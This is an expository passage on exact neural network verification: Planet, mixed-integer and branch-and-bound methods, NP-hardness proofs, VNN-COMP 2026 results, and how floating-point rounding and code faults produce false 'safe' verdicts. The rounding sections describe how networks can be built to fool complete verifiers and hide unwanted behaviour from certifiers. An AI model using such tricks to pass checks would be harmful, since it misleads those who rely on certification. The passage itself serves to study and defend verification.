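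Planet also records why the choices failed. Suppose it has chosen on, off and on for the ReLUs at 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. These choices require x to be at least 0.70, at most 0.75 and at least 0.80, which is impossible. To find which of them conflict, Planet allows each condition to be violated and minimises the total violation. It then enforces the condition that was violated most and solves again, repeating this until no solution remains. Here it enforces only the conditions for the ReLUs at 0.75 and 0.80, and records the rule "the ReLU at 0.75 is on or the ReLU at 0.80 is off". The rule doesn't involve the ReLU at 0.70, so it excludes two of the eight patterns. A similar rule for the ReLUs at 0.70 and 0.75 excludes the other two impossible patterns.

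Before splitting any cases, Planet narrows the range of every neuron. It adds the violation it is looking for to the linear program, then finds the lowest and highest value each neuron can still take. For the safe twin, the triangle relaxation allows a negative margin only between x = 0.083 and x = 0.961. This narrower range makes the triangles smaller, so repeating the calculation can narrow it further. After seven rounds, only inputs between about 0.734 and 0.755 remain. In the eighth round, the linear program has no solution, which proves the twin safe without any splits. On the example network, the range shrinks to the misclassified interval and stays there.

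Few networks are as easy as this one, which has one input and one hidden layer. The relaxation is therefore exact at both ends of the range, so every round narrows the bounds. Planet stops narrowing them once a round changes them by less than 1.0 in total.

Ehlers tested Planet on 500 questions about a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Yices and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. When Ehlers added Planet's linear limits to their input, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most questions, so good limits mattered at least as much as the specialised search.

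### Writing "on or off" as a number

Gurobi can solve these problems because a ReLU's two states can be written as a variable that is either 0 or 1. This gives a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues used this encoding for the exact solver that revealed PGD's misses on handwritten digits. For a ReLU with input u between l and h, output v and switch s, the constraints are:

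- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ u
- v ≤ h·s
- v ≤ u − l(1 − s)
- s = 0 or s = 1

If s = 0, the third constraint forces v to be 0, and the second then requires u to be at most 0. If s = 1, the second and fourth constraints give v = u, and the first requires u to be at least 0. The five constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

A mixed-integer solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow an output of at most h(u − l)/(h − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. So the solver starts from the triangle relaxation and tightens it by fixing the switches at 0 or 1, one at a time.

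The encoding is correct for any valid l and h, but loose values make it slow. If l = −1 and h = 1, the relaxation allows a ReLU's output to be as high as 0.5 when its input is 0. If l = −1,000 and h = 1,000, it allows an output as high as 500. Tjeng and colleagues put much of their effort into finding tight ranges, which also reveal ReLUs that need no switch. They verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of which could not change state within the small regions they checked.

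### Branch and bound

All of these solvers alternate between bounding a problem and splitting it. In its general form, branch and bound works as follows:

1. Compute a lower limit on the margin for the whole region.
2. If the limit is at least zero, the region is safe.
3. Otherwise, test the most promising input on the real network. If the network misclassifies it, stop.
4. Choose an undecided ReLU, make one case with it on and one with it off, and repeat for each case.

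On the example network, the triangle relaxation is lowest at x = 0.75, so the search finds the misclassification before splitting any cases. On the safe twin, the same input is spurious and the lower limit is −6.4, so the search has to split.

The number of splits needed depends on which ReLU the search splits first. If it splits on the ReLU at 0.75, the lower limit is exactly 0.1 in both cases, and the proof is complete after one split. If it splits on the ReLU at 0.70, the "off" case has a lower limit of 0.8, but the "on" case has a lower limit of −0.57 and needs another split. In a large network, a poor early choice can double the work many times over.

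Solving a linear program for every case is slow. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 verification competitions, instead uses CROWN's faster bounds and computes them for many cases at once on a graphics processor. Ordinary CROWN cannot use the fact that a split confines the input to part of the region. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this by adding a multiplier, β, for every split.

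Consider the case of the example network in which the ReLU at 0.70 is off. With the bounds computed for the whole region, CROWN's lower limit on the margin is 0.8 − 5.6x, which falls to −4.8 at x = 1. But x cannot exceed 0.70 in this case, so x − 0.70 is never positive. Adding β(x − 0.70), with β at least 0, can therefore only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid limit:

m(x) ≥ 0.8 − 5.6x + β(x − 0.70)

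With β = 5.6, the x terms cancel and the limit is −3.12 for every input. Gradient ascent finds good values of β the same way it finds α-CROWN's slopes. The limit is still negative because the ranges of the remaining ReLUs were computed before the split. Recomputing them would show that both ReLUs are off and raise the limit to 0.8.

In 2025, the developers added Clip-and-Verify, which tightens such ranges and removes parts of a case that are already proven safe. They say in Kaulen and colleagues' competition report that it more than halved the problem size and running time on one type of control network. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, extra linear conditions that exclude fractional switch values but no real input. In the example network, one such condition is that the switch at 0.80 cannot exceed the switch at 0.75, which expresses the same fact as Planet's learned rule.

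Some verifiers split the input region instead of the ReLUs. PyRAT does this for small networks and splits ReLUs in larger ones. Halving the range of one input can determine whether many ReLUs are active or inactive, but an image has thousands of inputs whose ranges could be halved.

### The price of completeness

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. If 100 of them produced all 2¹⁰⁰ cases, a computer that checked a million cases per second would need about 40 million billion years. Bounds usually rule out most cases, but there are strong reasons to think no method can do so for every network.

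Deciding whether a region contains a misclassified input is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if anyone given the right hint can quickly confirm a "yes" answer. Here the hint is which ReLUs are on and off for a misclassified input, and a linear program can confirm that an input with that pattern exists. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it.

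Translating one known NP-complete problem is enough to show this. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a clear translation from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to find truth values that make every clause true.

Each logical variable p becomes a network input z, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Two pairs of ReLUs turn z into signals for "p" and "not p":

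p: 2 ReLU(z − ½) − 2 ReLU(z − 1)

not p: 2 ReLU(½ − z) − 2 ReLU(−z)

The signal for "p" is 0 up to z = ½ and rises to 1 at z = 1. The signal for "not p" is 1 at z = 0 and falls to 0 at z = ½. Another pair of ReLUs adds the three signals in a clause and caps the sum s at 1:

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

The output adds up the clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, it equals the number of clauses that are true.

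An input between 0 and 1 cannot make "p" and "not p" both partly true, because their signals are never positive together. If z = 0.75, the signal for "p" is 0.5 and the signal for "not p" is 0. Rounding z to 1 raises the first signal to 1 and leaves the second at 0. Rounding every input in this way therefore never lowers the output.

If a formula with K clauses can be satisfied, the network's output can reach K; otherwise it never exceeds K − 1. With the margin defined as K − ½ minus the output, a misclassified input exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore solve all 3-SAT problems quickly. The network is fairly small, with 1,261 neurons for 100 variables and 430 clauses.

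No one knows whether any algorithm can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, which is the P versus NP question. If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, every sound and complete verifier takes longer than polynomial time on some networks. A verifier that reaches its time limit on such a network can stop without finding an existing misclassification.

Worst-case hardness does not make every such network difficult. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas were satisfiable. α,β-CROWN and three other tools settled all 100 cases. NNV found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other 50 networks safe.

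### Small networks can be hard too

Limiting a network to a few inputs does not help if the network may be deep. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that the problem is NP-hard even with one input and one output. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) also prove hardness for one-input networks in *Additive Models Explained*, which studies models that add up one small network per input.

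One number can replace many logical variables because layers can fold the input range. The function

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. Applying it ten times takes 20 ReLUs and divides the range into 1,024 linear pieces, one for each combination of ten true-or-false values.

Visiting every linear piece of a shallow network is manageable when the network has few inputs, because the time needed is a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent that grows with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that every algorithm needs an exponent that grows in proportion to the number of inputs, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, the widely believed conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. Visiting every piece is therefore close to the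 best possible method in the worst case.

Verification is also hard for networks with narrow layers. Bournez and colleagues proved that verifying a single pass through a network four neurons wide is NP-complete, and that verifying repeated passes can be undecidable. If the number of passes is limited, the problem stays NP-complete when its description is as long as the number of passes. But when the limit is written in binary, a few digits can stand for an enormous number of passes, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete. NEXP provably contains harder problems than any in NP.

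Wurm reports a result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that adding small random noise to every weight and bias is not enough to make hard networks easy to verify. Even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average, unless NP-complete problems have efficient randomised algorithms.

### From 300 ReLUs to the 2026 competition

Reluplex's main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. That year, Ehlers ran Planet on a digit classifier with 18 ReLUs and 48 pooling nodes. Each pooling node outputs the largest of 16 values, so it creates 16 cases instead of the two that a ReLU creates.

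Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that changing each non-border pixel by up to 8% could not make the network classify a particular image of a 3 as a 4. For changes of up to 12%, it had no answer after four hours. Ehlers also used Planet to search for an image that the network scored higher as a 2 than as any other digit, by a given margin. Planet found one for a margin of 30 in about 33 minutes and proved in under five minutes that none existed for a margin of 50. For a margin of 35, it again ran out of time. The hardest questions were those close to the network's true limit, where ruling out a counterexample requires very tight bounds and any counterexample that exists is rare.

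The annual competition, VNN-COMP, is now the broadest test of exact search. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools in 2026, compared with the seven ranked in 2025. Teams could choose between rented computers of equal cost, and they set their tools' parameters themselves. Whoever proposes a question chooses its time limit, and the limits for one set of questions normally total at most six hours. The best tool on each set receives 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a set of 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080.

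The regular track consists of the sets that at least half of the participants voted to include. In 2026 it had 24 sets with 3,373 questions in total. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), finding counterexamples for 1,182 and proofs for 1,982. It scored 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400.

| Set of questions | Total | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
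| VGG16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
| Hard certified-training set | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |
| Whole regular track | 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 | 2,679 | 2,637 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu question. α,β-CROWN took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds on each of the first fourteen in the published list. It also proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the 138-million-parameter network in which DLV had searched only a small share of the hidden outputs.

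The certified-training set shows the current limit, but its low success rate is partly by design. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the set, chose its questions according to how long α,β-CROWN had previously taken on them. Of the 60 questions, 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds and another 18 had not finished within 1,000 seconds. The average time limit in the competition was six minutes. α,β-CROWN left 22 questions open, which doesn't show how many of those regions contain a misclassification.

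Vibecheck, a verifier written by AI, came second with 2,279 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, created it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines established techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and tuned ReLU slopes, with its own branch and bound on a graphics processor. In its first year, it finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, which had come second and third in 2025. This suggests that building a strong verifier from published methods no longer takes years of programming.

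### Counterexamples that verifiers missed

The competition results also show directly how often a verifier misses an existing misclassification. When one tool submits a valid counterexample, every tool that returned none for the same question has missed one. The published totals don't show which tool found which counterexamples, but they give a minimum number of misses.

| Set of questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NNV | SuperSimple |
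|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 12 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 38 | 39 | 10 | 35 |
| Hard certified-training set | 11 | 11 | 3 | 11 |

On CIFAR-100, NNV missed at least 21 misclassifications that other tools found. On TinyImageNet, even the overall winner missed at least one. NNV can perform an exact analysis, but it guarantees a result only if the analysis finishes, and the time limit here averaged 100 seconds per question.

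SuperSimple finds counterexamples only with PGD and does not split cases. It still matched the leaders on two of these three sets and found 1,007 counterexamples in the whole track. A good attack therefore accounts for most of the misclassifications found in practice. NNV begins with a fixed number of simulations, and this weaker initial search probably hurt its results more than its slower proofs did.

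PGD's success on these sets doesn't carry over to networks with uninformative gradients. One set uses traffic-sign classifiers with the sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No tool proved safety for any of the remaining questions.

Counterexamples selected to resist attack are also hard to find. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues planted some in convolutional networks, and none of the verifiers they tested found them. The 2026 competition used a new set of 60 questions of this type. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39 and SuperSimple found none. This is a large improvement over 2024, though the two sets use different networks. Teams may also tune their tools for each set, so it is unclear from the totals whether splitting cases or a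 better attack made the difference.

### Searching for counterexamples first

An exact search can process its open cases in any order, and many verifiers take them in the order in which they arose. The order affects the running time only if the region contains a misclassification, because the search can then stop as soon as it finds one. In a safe region, the verifier has to settle every case. If there are 1,000 open cases, each takes a second, and only one contains a counterexample, the search could find it after one second or after nearly 17 minutes.

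*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) describes Oliva, a verifier that estimates which cases are most likely to contain a counterexample and checks those first. A very negative lower limit is one sign of a promising case, but loose bounds can also produce one. Bounds become tighter with each split, so a limit that is still negative after many splits is better evidence than the same limit after only a few.

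Oliva has two versions. The greedy one always takes the most promising case. The other uses simulated annealing, which makes many random choices early and fewer later, so that a misleading early estimate does not confine the search to one part of the region. Zhang and colleagues report that Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The speedup should be much smaller on safe regions.

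A good search order cannot make up for slow or loose bounds. ACT, whose search draws on Oliva and several related methods, came tenth in the 2026 competition. It found 14 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, while the leaders found 33.

A verifier that splits ReLUs is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, whatever order it searches in, because the number of cases is finite and it eventually reaches them all. A verifier that splits the input region can keep halving forever, so its guarantee depends on the search order. Suppose the lowest margin in one part of the region is exactly zero, and the bounds there are always slightly negative. A greedy search could keep splitting that part and never return to another part that contains a misclassification. To keep the guarantee, the verifier must eventually examine every open case.

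## Rounding errors and faults in the verifier

The proof that an exact search cannot miss a misclassification assumes that the verifier calculates exactly, that it analyses the same network its user runs, and that its code contains no mistakes. But rounding inside the solver can turn a slightly negative margin into a positive one. The deployed network also rounds, so it can misclassify an input that the exact mathematical network labels correctly. A programming fault can make the verifier compute bounds for the wrong network. Any one of these failures can lead a method that is correct in theory to report "safe" when the deployed network misclassifies an input.

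### Rounding inside the solver

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of digits and an exponent, and round each result to a number they can store. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits (about 16 decimal digits), and single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 (about 7 decimal digits).

Errors this small matter most when the lowest margin is close to zero. Raising the safe twin's weights from 20, 40 and 20 to 22, 44 and 22 would reduce its lowest margin to exactly zero. With weights of 22.000001, 44.000002 and 22.000001, the lowest margin would be −0.00000005, and the network would misclassify x = 0.75. A solver whose result is off by one ten-millionth could compute a positive margin and return "safe".

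Most exact verifiers use solvers that risk rounding errors for the sake of speed. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, point out that SMT-based verifiers use inexact floating-point arithmetic, as do the mixed-integer solvers that other verifiers rely on. They also cite earlier reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify (the exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues) occasionally gave wrong results on large test sets.

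The error can be large. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built small networks in which rounding removes a quantity that decides the label. They tried 8,500 parameter settings, and in every one the region contained a misclassification that was not borderline. MIPVerify returned "safe" every time, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source solver GLPK.

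These networks were designed to make the verifier fail, so the experiment does not show how often it fails on ordinary networks. The weakness matters most when a network's supplier has a reason to deceive the person checking it. Zombori and colleagues showed that the same method can hide a larger network's unwanted behaviour from the verifier, and they worry that suppliers who need a certificate might use it. Their defence, which makes a very small change to the network's weights before verification, stops this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

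### The deployed network is a different function

Even a verifier that made no rounding errors would analyse the network in exact arithmetic, whereas the network runs in floating point, where the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer kept only two significant digits and evaluated the safe twin at x = 1, where the exact margin is 1.2. The five terms are 0.8, 0.4, −6, 10 and −4. Adding them in that order gives 1.2. Starting with 10 + 0.8 gives 10.8, which rounds to 11. Adding 0.4 gives 11.4, which also rounds to 11, and subtracting 6 and 4 gives 1.0.

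Double precision has the same problem with larger numbers. It cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, which rounds to 2⁵³, so

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

A network file normally specifies which numbers to add but not the order in which to add them. The software library and the processor determine the order, and a graphics processor may split one long sum among many small units.

A verifier can protect its own calculations with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Calculating 2⁵³ + 1 this way gives the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves the interval from 0 to 2. This contains both the exact answer, 1, and the rounded answer, 0. But if the verifier subtracts before adding 1, no step needs rounding and the interval contains only 1. That bound is correct for the exact sum, but it excludes the 0 that a deployed network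 outputs if it adds 1 before subtracting.

In a 2025 paper, Szász and colleagues prove that with interval arithmetic and its variants, an interval guaranteed to contain a network's exact output need not contain the output of the deployed network. They call a guarantee about the exact output theoretical soundness and one about the deployed output practical soundness. They also built networks whose behavior depends on where they run. Every verifier they tested failed on these networks, and they know of no sound verifier that would not fail. This includes verifiers based on bound propagation, even though those that round outward are immune to the solver errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited.

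Networks trained in the standard way are affected too. Jia and Rinard trained a digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier this way and left them unaltered. They took 32 pictures from each dataset and adjusted each one until MIPVerify could only just prove it safe. Then they searched for misclassifications using five ways of computing a convolution, all available in the PyTorch library. The table shows for how many of the 32 pictures they found a misclassification.

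| Processor and method | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total, the running network's output contradicted the verifier's result in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which rearranges the calculation to save time and has larger rounding errors, had the most contradictions on both datasets. These figures include the effects of rounding in both the solver and the deployed network. The pictures were chosen to be borderline, so the failure rate on ordinary pictures should be far lower.

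Loose bounds gave some protection against rounding errors, because CROWN can prove a region safe only if the region has some margin to spare. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digits safe but none of the adjusted ones, all of which MIPVerify declared safe. This protection is not guaranteed, because Jia and Rinard could also make CROWN fail when they were free to design the network.

### Is a safety cushion enough?

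Verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed to be safe, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, may not make up for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard reject this approach because nobody has shown that the errors are smaller than the margin, and in some networks they may be much larger.

A cushion is justified if it comes from a proven limit on the error. Numerical analysts have one for sums. If a computer adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about

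(n − 1) × u × (the sum of the numbers' sizes),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 0.00000006 in single precision. For the safe twin at x = 1, the sizes of the five terms add up to 21.2, so the additions can change the margin by at most about 0.000005. The twin's lowest margin of 0.1 is more than enough to absorb an error of that size. For the sum with 2⁵³ in double precision, the same formula gives a limit of 4, which is larger than the answer itself.

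I think this explains why the objection is serious for networks from an untrusted source and much less serious for a network that its user trained. Ordinary networks rarely contain enormous terms that cancel. But the formula covers only additions. A full analysis must also track the errors from layer to layer, and a method such as Winograd's needs a separate analysis because it calculates different intermediate quantities.

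### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Programming faults are harder to anticipate, since theorems about a method don't apply to code that implements it incorrectly. Comparing tools reveals some of these faults, but only when one tool finds a counterexample to a property that another reports as safe. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proving every property in a vision transformer benchmark. No participant found a counterexample, so no result contradicted Marabou, but its proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

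Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench for this situation. They planted the counterexamples themselves, so they could recognise a false "safe" without a second tool. Each input is a random list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with one of two labels. For each network, they chose ten regions in which to plant a counterexample close to the edge and planted none in ten others, so that developers could not assume every region was unsafe.

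Planting a counterexample conflicts with training the network to resist attack. If the wrong class leads by a lot at the planted input, attacks find it easily, so training stops increasing the lead once it reaches 0.01. The network also trains against attack inputs from the last 300 rounds, because learning to resist the newest ones tends to undo earlier progress. When the researchers used only the newest inputs, no counterexample stayed hidden in any of the four settings they tried.

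The result resembles the dent in the example network, but in many more dimensions. On two of the networks, the planted counterexamples were an average of 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from the nearest correctly classified input, in regions with radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

Some verifiers answered "safe" for regions that contained these counterexamples:

| Verifier | False "safe" answers |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 |
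| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

The first five verifiers were tested on 206 cases they could get wrong. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou were tested on 186, because they could not process the vision transformers.

All the errors by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the values inside it. The library auto_LiRPA, which both verifiers use to calculate bounds, treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width. In these networks the window moved by a different distance, so the library silently calculated bounds for a different network. Comparing the two verifiers might never have revealed the fault, since they shared it. The library's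 developers have since corrected it. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its connection to Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

A verifier that passes the test can still be faulty. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. When the tools discarded a random share of the new cases at each split, neither gave a false "safe" until the share reached 38% to 45%, depending on the tool and network. When the researchers shrank the bounds instead, the first error appeared at 26% to 50%. The questions are so hard that a damaged verifier often runs out of time before giving a wrong answer.

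SoundnessBench has since become part of the annual competition. In 2025, every question in it had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues could treat any "safe" answer as a likely sign of a fault. The 2026 set also includes regions that appear to be safe, and five tools each proved 14 of them safe. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for eight answers on this set and α,β-CROWN for one.

### When does a counterexample count?

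Rounding also makes it harder to judge the tools, because an input can be a counterexample on one computer and not on another. Earlier competitions therefore let submitted counterexamples violate the question's constraints by up to a small tolerance, but Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the question.

On the region from 0 to 0.7364, just short of the misclassified inputs, the example network's lowest margin is about 0.0026, so a tool that answers "safe" is correct. If the organisers allowed inputs to lie outside the region by up to 0.0001, another tool could submit x = 0.7365 as a counterexample, because the margin there is −0.0004. Both tools would then be right, although they gave opposite answers.

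For 2026, the organisers therefore tightened the rules:

- The submitted input must lie in the region exactly, with no tolerance.
- The organisers run the network on it themselves, with a fixed version of the software ONNX Runtime on a CPU.
- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool that answered "safe".
- If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the answer goes into a separate class. It earns full points but does not refute a "safe".

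An input with a margin of 0.00005 would fall into the separate class, so opposite answers can still both earn points, but only when the output is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation. The fixed software makes the result repeatable but not exact, because ONNX Runtime also rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such details can still affect how an input very close to the border is classified.

### What the counts of incorrect results include

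The 2026 report lists incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools in the regular track. The list's heading adds "or Missing CE", so it also counts "unsafe" answers given without a counterexample.

| Tool | Count | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
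| SuperSimple | 14 | networks built from 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | shifted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | networks built from 3-SAT formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These penalties may reflect invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, and the tool received credit for none of them. The cause of NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on sentence classifiers is unclear. The two best tools found 662 unsafe regions and 418 safe ones in that set, while NeuralSAT received credit for 573 counterexamples and 390 proofs. Given these totals, the 86 penalties could all be for defective counterexamples or all be for false "safe" answers.

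A count of zero does not prove soundness either, because a false "safe" normally goes unnoticed unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. In the 2026 set of vision transformers, which dates from 2023, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may have been better on these networks, but the competition could not check the additional proofs, just as it could not check Marabou's in 2023. The organisers plan to explore using known answers where a question's design provides them.

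### Remedies and what they cost

Outward rounding adds relatively little computation, and some verifiers already use it. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on CPUs, but not on the graphics processors it uses for larger networks. To cover the deployed network as well, the verifier must allow for every order of addition that might occur, or its user must fix the order in advance. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results apply to. Users would then know that a proof no longer applies if they switch to a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip.

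A solver that used exact fractions would make no rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard doubt that it would be fast enough, and every step that prepares the problem for it would also have to be exact. Even then, the proof would apply only to a network that also calculates exactly, and they know of no deep learning library that supports this. A more practical option is to change the network. If its weights and outputs are multiples of fixed steps that are large compared with any possible rounding error, the computer can round each result to the correct multiple. The verifier and the deployed network then calculate exactly the same function. However, researchers had done much less work on robust training and verification for this restricted kind of network.

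Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that only this approach would detect. The activation function softsign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so a slightly larger input gives a smaller output.

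Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 short C programs whose correct verdicts were known in advance. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs, the wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, whereas specialised verifiers handle whole networks by ignoring implementation details. Supplying explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh did not visibly improve the general-purpose verifiers' results.

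Checkable proofs address faults in both the solver and the rest of the verifier. The verifier writes down its reasoning, and a much simpler program checks it. For the safe twin, splitting on the ReLU at 0.75 leaves a short calculation for each side. When that ReLU is off, x is at most 0.75, and the triangle relaxation limits the output v of the ReLU at 0.70 to at most x/15. Therefore

m(x) = 0.8 + 0.4x − 20v ≥ 0.8 − (14/15)x ≥ 0.1.

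The checker only needs to confirm these inequalities and a similar line for the other side, which it can do in exact fractions. How the verifier found them doesn't matter, even if it rounded along the way. However, the proof grows with the number of cases, so a search that needed a million cases produces about a million such records. A proof about the exact network also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed one. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof systems work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs of safety as a longer-term goal for the competition.

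ACT includes a check that needs less computation. It runs the network on sampled inputs and tests whether the values fall within the verifier's calculated bounds. In the example network, the ReLU that switches at 0.70 can output up to 0.3. If a faulty verifier put the limit at 0.2, a single run at x = 0.95 would produce 0.25 and expose the fault. Because the test compares intermediate values, it can detect errors that never change a final verdict. But like any search by sampling, it cannot prove that the bounds are correct.
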